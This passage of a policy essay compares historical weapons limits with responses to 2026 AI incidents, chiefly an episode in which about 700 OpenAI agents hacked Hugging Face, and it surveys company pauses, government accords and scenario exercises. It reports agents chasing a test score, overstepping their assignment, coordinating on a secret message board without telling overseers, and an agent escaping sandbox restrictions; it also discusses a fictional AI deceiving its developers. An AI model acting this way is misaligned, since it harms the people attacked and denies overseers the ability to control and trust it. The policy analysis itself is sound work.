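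Nixon nevertheless made an exception 21 months after Thule. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri describe how he tried to frighten Soviet leaders into helping to end the Vietnam War. In October 1969, B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs flew over the Arctic toward the Soviet Union and back. The public knew nothing about it, so an American who followed the news would have thought the air force had given up such flights for good.

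### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while experts weighed the risks and benefits. Scientists had argued about this research since 2011, when two teams altered a bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. The pause followed accidents earlier in 2014, when staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mishandled anthrax and may have exposed dozens of colleagues, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington.

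The government enforced the pause through its grants, so it could only ask privately funded laboratories to stop. An agency head could also exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security." The pause at first affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) exempted 10 of them, the first within months.

Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH ruled that it did not cover work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan under a grant to the American organization EcoHealth Alliance. The NIH required the researchers to stop if their altered viruses grew much faster than the originals. Scientists and politicians still disagree about whether the ruling was right. A cap on dangerous AI research would raise the same difficulty, because nobody can be sure what an experiment will produce before running it.

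The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest experiments. Officials had described the pause as temporary from the start, and many virologists argued that the research would help the world prepare for a pandemic. Domestic demand for the benefits was enough to bring the research back, and foreign rivalry played little part. In May 2025, after years of argument about the origin of Covid-19, President Trump ordered a new suspension until officials wrote a stricter policy.

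### The mine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits antipersonnel mines, which often kill civilians long after a war ends. Members must destroy their stocks and report on their progress. Campaigners publish an annual survey called Landmine Monitor, but no agency carries out routine inspections. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

Russia's neighbors joined the ban on antipersonnel mines even though Russia had not, beginning with Lithuania in 2003 and ending with Finland and Poland about a decade later (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*). Russia has the world's largest stockpile of these mines, so its neighbors knew it was not observing the ban, yet they kept to it for years.

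An invasion came to seem more likely, and mines more useful. In 2023 dense Russian minefields did much to stop a Ukrainian counteroffensive. In March 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the defense ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel mines. They cited growing threats from Russia and Belarus (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*) and wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" for their armed forces (JURIST, 2025, *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns*). The three Baltic states left on December 27, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026.

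The treaty's exit rules probably led the five states to leave sooner. A member can leave six months after giving notice, but not while it is at war. Ukraine, a member since 2005, could not leave when it needed mines during the war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) describes this as unlawful, and the other members rejected it. Delval and Rogers think Ukraine's predicament helps explain why the five states left while they still could. An AI treaty that prevented withdrawal in a crisis could likewise lead members to leave when they feared one was coming.

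A state can leave the treaty banning landmines faster than it can rebuild its stock of them. Finland plans to build a million mines, according to Newdick's *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (2026). The army hopes to start production in 2028 and intends to lay mines only in an emergency, according to 凤凰网's *为应对可能与俄爆发的战争，芬兰计划在边境埋设一百万枚地雷* (2026). Poland's prime minister wants to be able to mine the country's borders within 48 hours of a threat, according to a news item in *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*. A government that had kept a copy of a banned AI model would not need a factory to bring it back into use.

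The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, but in late 2024 it sent some to Ukraine, which Landmine Monitor (2025) counts as a breach of a 32-year moratorium. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that the Biden administration called the shipments a "limited exception." Within 13 months, Hegseth rescinded the administration's wider restrictions and let commanders decide when to use some kinds of mines. The change of president probably contributed more to this general loosening than the earlier exemption for one war did.

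Most members of the landmine ban treaty have stayed in it. Dominican Republic Post's *Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria* (2026) puts membership at 162 states after Lebanon joined. Norway, which also borders Russia, remains a member. The harm that led to the ban continues. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, more than in any year since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

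### Poison gas in the Second World War

Gas killed or injured more than a million people in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use but allowed countries to make and store it, and provided no inspectors. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas. When war broke out in 1939, Britain, France and Germany promised to observe the Protocol but kept stocks in case the others did not. None of the main powers used gas on a large scale on the battlefield in Europe during the war.

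Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, and the evidence for it is good. In May 1942 Churchill warned that if Germany used gas against Soviet troops, Britain would drop it on German cities. Germany had nerve gases far deadlier than anything the Allies had, but its experts told its leaders that the Allies might have them too. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate with gas. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, both against opponents with little ability to retaliate.

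In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and sank an American ship with a secret cargo of mustard gas. The gas injured more than 600 servicemen and killed over 80. The Americans had brought it so they could retaliate if Germany used gas first. Neither side treated the incident as a reason to begin a gas war, although the cargo could easily have looked like preparation for a first strike.

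Political scientist Jeffrey Legro gives a different explanation in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995). He argues that officers on both sides disliked gas because it did not suit the kind of war they had trained for, so their armies neither pressed for it nor prepared well to use it. Both explanations could be true. If Legro is right, the gas case is less encouraging for limits on AI, because the Pentagon is trying to adopt AI faster.

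### Why some limits lasted

The availability of substitutes explains more of the record than any other factor. The United States gave up germ weapons when it had nuclear ones, and stopped keeping bombers in the air when it had missiles. The superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere when they could test underground, and American laboratories now rely on computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. A good substitute makes a weapon easier to give up but doesn't guarantee that a government will do so. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and still built a vast germ program.

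Hindsight can also make any weapon that a state managed without look replaceable. In 1966 American generals argued that missiles did not justify stopping the airborne alert, but the flights stopped two years later. Anyone trying to predict which AI limits will last would have to judge the substitutes beforehand, with much of the advice coming from people who want to keep the original.

Verification mattered less than one might expect. It helped the ban on atmospheric tests, and its absence let the Soviet Union hide its germ program. But the limits on gas, mines and airborne alerts, and Nixon's renunciation, lasted for years with little or no outside inspection. Uncertainty about a rival also did little to end limits. The Soviet Union left the test moratorium without claiming that the Americans had tested in secret, and Finland knew that Russia had mines. Soviet officials may have built germ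 weapons partly because they thought the Americans were cheating, but they may also have found that belief convenient. Trump's threat to resume testing is the clearest example of the second premise, and he had not carried out the threat by October 2026.

Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint on gas and some of the restraint on nuclear testing. It has little to do with mines, because Russia already had them, or with the funding pause, which was a domestic matter. It also failed to prevent the Soviet Union from resuming nuclear tests in 1961. Soviet leaders could expect American tests to follow, but they had a long series ready and the United States did not. Similarly, a government's threat to restart AI development would deter rivals less if that government had dismantled its data centers.

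Threats were rising before the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961 and before states withdrew from the mine ban. But the European powers did not use gas weapons against each other in the Second World War, even when they were fighting for survival, and the United States continued to forgo biological weapons through the tense early 1980s. A rising threat seems to weaken a ban mainly when the banned weapon would help to meet that threat. Mines can slow an invading army along a thinly defended border, while a disease would take days to make soldiers ill and might spread to the defenders.

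The influence of norms is harder to measure, since weapons often became taboo at about the same time as they lost military value. The Nazi government did not use gas on the battlefield, but moral objections were clearly not the reason, since it was murdering people in gas chambers. Norms may have had more effect on how governments abandoned their commitments. The Soviet Union hid its germ program and lied about Sverdlovsk, while the five states that left the mine ban gave notice, explained their reasons and promised to respect the laws of war. Norms probably also help explain why so few other states left the ban.

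On the whole, the record supports the first premise better than the second. States kept limits on weapons they did not much need, even when rivals had those weapons, and were more likely to drop limits on weapons they thought would help them. This suggests that limits on AI that breaks into networks or does AI research may not last, and that limits on systems that older models can replace have a better chance.

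### How much six cases can prove

Three or four of the six limits lasted longer than ten years, depending on whether the testing case is taken to be the moratorium or the partial ban. If these were a random sample, three successes out of six would be consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from 12 to 88 percent. But the sample is not random, because all six cases are well known, and well-known cases tend to be dramatic successes or failures.

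Other examples from the same period could give a much gloomier picture. The United States had agreed in the 1930s that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Taken alone, this case would suggest that limits collapse on the first day of a war. Britain avoided bombing German towns in the first months of the war but began attacking industrial targets in the Ruhr in May 1940. Legro studied both of these limits alongside the one on gas.

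The sample also leaves out limits that governments refused to adopt. Jervis's example of the hydrogen bomb is one, because the United States decided to build it. Governments agree most readily to give up what they value least, so a list of adopted limits probably makes limits in general look more durable than they are. A failed takeover attempt might frighten governments into giving up something they valued highly, and there are few good precedents for that.

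Secret violations bias the record in the same direction. The Soviet germ program went on for more than 15 years before a senior defector revealed its scale. A secret program with a 5 percent chance of exposure each year would have a 36 percent chance of staying hidden for 20 years. Some of the limits in the table with no known breach may have had one. Hidden breaches are most likely where the banned activity is small and leaves little trace, as running a copied AI model would.

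None of these weapons could act against its owner on purpose. A pathogen comes closest, since it can spread beyond anyone's control and infect the side that released it, but it has no aims. That risk of infection was one reason American officials thought germ weapons were of little use. If officials believed that an AI system had dangerous aims, they might treat it with more caution than governments ever showed toward bombs or germs. Unlike a bomb, an AI system could also argue for its own release if officials consulted it about whether the limits were still necessary.

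## How companies and governments responded to AI incidents in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Nobody had asked the agents to do harm. The economic damage was minimal and nobody was hurt, so the incident is a weak test of what governments would do after an AI takeover attempt, but it is the closest one so far.

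### Why the attack was not a takeover attempt

Defense One's *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* reports that METR, a research nonprofit that led an outside investigation, found that the agents "seemed primarily motivated" to get the highest possible score on a test, which is a different aim from gaining lasting power.

The agents' behavior was still alarming, because agents that hide their work from the people in charge would be dangerous with almost any goal. Many recognized that hacking real companies was not part of their assignment, and most continued anyway. About 1,200 agents shared a secret message board. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, investigators found only a handful that considered telling OpenAI about it, and none that did.

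The finding about motive is also provisional. The outside team examined a narrow slice of the records and relied heavily on AI to read them, and the AI sometimes missed evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who co-led the work for METR, said that in many ways it had "only scratched the surface" of what the agents did and why.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot." In September, Amodei said he wanted to slow AI development because of the attack and because AI had begun to speed up AI research. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He also warned against dismissing the attack as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

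People could also find reason to blame OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier.

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused several kinds of work in the following months. These pauses show how long a worried developer will hold back and why it starts again, though they were not limits in the strict sense.

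Most of the pauses affected either pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting text, or reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

| Measure | Start | End | Stated cause | Reason for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops research jobs in which models could run code or reach the internet | July, right after the attack | Job by job | The attack | Safer conditions for each job |
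| OpenAI pauses work on its Astra model that falls short of new security rules | August 7 | Job by job | Astra's hacking ability | Stronger security |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Announced August 18 | After two weeks | The attack and Astra's hacking ability | Better security and monitoring |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by August 18 | No date given | The attack and Astra's hacking ability | To end when there is more evidence of alignment |
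| OpenAI halts training and testing of its most capable models | September 20 | October 1 | A new escape from a test environment | Additional safeguards |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced September 28 | A later model came out in November | Unauthorized behavior in tests | OpenAI replaced the model |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | Announced November 30 | January 2027 at the earliest | Security and alignment, with no incident | To end when Anthropic is ready |

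Only the first measure had the attack as its sole stated cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the other jobs one at a time. It attributes the August pause and the held run to both the attack and early evidence that Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's safety policy uses that level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

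The earlier Astra pause had a separate cause. OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical rating, and that Astra had played no part in the attack. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. By September 11 Astra was on the market. Demand for it had strained OpenAI's computers so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Astra was therefore released at most five weeks after the first warning about it. OpenAI had added safeguards by then, but Astra's hacking ability was the kind that a government would most need to restrict after a takeover attempt.

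The September halt followed a new escape, which OpenAI considered less serious than the July attack. On September 20 an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff responded three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The company scrapped the agent's training run and planned a new one.

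OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The halt lasted 11 days. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was training its frontier models without an internet connection. It could also stop their output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

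OpenAI did not cite a competitor's progress as a reason for restarting, which is weak evidence against the argument that rivalry would undo limits. The longest pause known to have ended lasted two weeks, while Chinese models trail American ones by roughly three to nine months. No foreign rival could have caught up in that time, so OpenAI never had to choose between safety and its lead over China. A year-long pause would have tested the argument much better.

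The pauses also did not interrupt service for the companies' customers. During the September halt, ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid developer services kept running. A company that depends on its customers stops commercial uses last, if at all, whereas a state concerned only with security would probably keep them suspended the longest. If a government left the details to developers after a takeover attempt, it could therefore end up with strict rules for research and hardly any for the models already in use.

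Safety also requires computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running them. If two companies had equal resources and only one monitored its models, that company would be at a noticeable disadvantage.

### Rivalry between companies

Before the attack, rivalry had already weakened one promise to stop. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, the result could be "a world that is less safe," according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

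Anthropic applied the argument about rival states to companies and gave up its promise to pause, without waiting for a rival to break a promise. It still paused some work in the summer when its own models misbehaved, although it no longer had a duty to do so. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own security tests and disclosed three escapes. It then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused nonessential training, 北京商报 reports.

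In September Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might address the same problem by coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui thought consensus could be difficult. Two weeks later OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that became law, the burden would no longer fall only on careful developers.

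### What Anthropic's six-week delay achieves

Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay on November 30. He said that no security incident had prompted it and that the company mainly wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

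Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 42-day delay of one pretraining run will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

Anthropic also announced an experiment that may matter more, in which it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on stronger ones. Lifland projects that maintaining this delay throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

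A limit on pretraining could therefore achieve much less than its length suggests if developers are allowed to keep using their existing models for research. The estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty and measure only delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its weights, the limit could be worth much more than three extra days.

Amodei still rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he wants a law that lets the government block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports such a power but doubts that slowing down at home would be enough without an agreement with China.

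### What governments did

No government appears to have responded to the attack with a binding limit on training or deploying advanced AI. The four best-known responses were a voluntary accord, a channel for discussing incidents, a declaration and an appeal.

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies met at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding." The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to Basu. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

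The accord mentions future "laws or regulations," which leaves room for stricter rules. Amodei called it only "a start." David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed the rapid expansion of data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). More data centers would make any later cap on training harder to enforce, because growing stockpiles of chips give states less time to respond to cheating.

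Three days earlier, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments had announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither government agreed to any restrictions. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

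Such a channel could still be useful after a takeover attempt, because AI agents may make it harder to trace a cyberattack to a particular country. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Defense One that a tactic may now look Russian or Chinese, but that this clue disappears if everybody's agents use the same tactics. If a Chinese system escaped and attacked American networks, Beijing could call to explain before Washington retaliated. However, American officials would have no way to check the explanation, and a government that had ordered the attack would give the same one.

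On November 9, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign, so the agreement does little about their rivalry, which matters most.

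Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He has no power to impose such a framework.

Some binding rules were already in place. The European Union's AI Act gave regulators new powers over general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, a date legislators had set in 2024. The Commerce Department's order against foreign users of Anthropic's models came in June, before the attack, and November's chip rule restricts Chinese developers rather than American ones. The American government seems to have found it easier to restrict what rivals could get than what its own companies could build.

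### How often officials cited rivalry

Trump cited rivalry in September when he rejected a slowdown and cooperation with China, and so did House Speaker Mike Johnson when he opposed a moratorium. Officials also gave other reasons. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

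Two of the most powerful people in Washington cited the race with China, but neither needed that argument to reach his conclusion. Politicians who dislike regulation and want economic growth might have refused a binding limit even if China had no AI industry. A few prominent quotations also cannot show how often rivalry was the deciding reason, because it is a respectable reason to give in public, and an official thinking of campaign donors or share prices could well give it too.

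Companies make a similar appeal to national security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. These positions are hard to combine without an agreement between countries, because a government that sees such a stake will ask why it alone should observe the limits.

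Restrictions can backfire when a rival's technology is available. During the attack, Hugging Face's engineers wanted to use OpenAI's tools to study how the agents had got in, but OpenAI's safeguards against misuse blocked them, so they used a Chinese open-weight model instead. If a government banned hacking-capable models at home, its hospitals and power companies would probably also turn to a rival's models, and their complaints would be a strong argument for an exemption.

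### Public opinion as a pressure for limits

Voters are more willing to slow AI development than the White House has been. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. The Future of Life Institute found in a 2025 poll, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI*, that 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

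Both surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face, which may have raised support for limits. But neither measured whether people would still favor limits after learning that China had kept going. Respondents also gave up nothing by supporting rules in general, and a ban that shut down a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people would test that support much more.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions on AI are building. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by Transformer (2026), judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. It also found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Public worry probably makes limits easier to adopt after a takeover attempt, but it is less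 likely to protect them for years, because the public would lose interest while the armed forces kept asking for exemptions.

### Exercises and scenarios

Nobody has seen a cabinet respond to a real AI takeover attempt, so researchers have simulated one. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) describes crisis exercises in which former officials and others played the president's senior national security advisers during a wave of damaging cyberattacks. The participants did not know at first who or what was behind the attacks, and their choices depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state or AI agents acting on their own.

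That result fits the earlier point that blaming a rival does little to encourage restraint. A president who suspects China will look for ways to retaliate, and may want the most capable AI systems to do so. One who suspects a runaway AI will want help from its developer and perhaps from Beijing. But RAND's exercises concern the immediate response, and a few hours of play can't show whether a government would keep its limits on AI through three budgets and an election.

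In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, researchers at a fictional American company called OpenBrain find evidence that their best AI system is deceiving them and working toward its own goals. The evidence is worrying but inconclusive, and a Chinese project is about two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to slow down or keep using the system.

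The story then has two endings. In one, the committee votes to continue, and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain restricts the suspect system and builds more transparent ones. The government uses its emergency powers to give OpenBrain much of its American competitors' computing power, so that the country can slow down without losing its lead.

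Both endings support the premise that a close rival makes restraint harder, but only because they were written that way. The two-month gap, the ambiguous evidence and the result of each vote were invented, so the six-to-four split doesn't show how a real committee would divide. The scenario is more useful for its account of what slowing down requires. Even in the hopeful ending, the government has to concentrate AI in a single company to get a short pause, and then goes on to build superintelligence. That is closer to a brief delay than to the lasting limits a government might adopt after a takeover attempt.

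Repeated games give slightly better evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players run companies and governments that compete to develop AI. Facilitators who had run the games over four years reported that races were destabilizing and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. But the rules reflect their designers' beliefs about AI, and people who sign up to play may already share those beliefs.

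Role-play can reveal options and confusions that planners have missed, such as not knowing whom to call in Beijing. It is much worse at measuring how much danger a government would accept to stay ahead, because a player who switches off the country's best AI system suffers no real loss if the other team keeps its own running.
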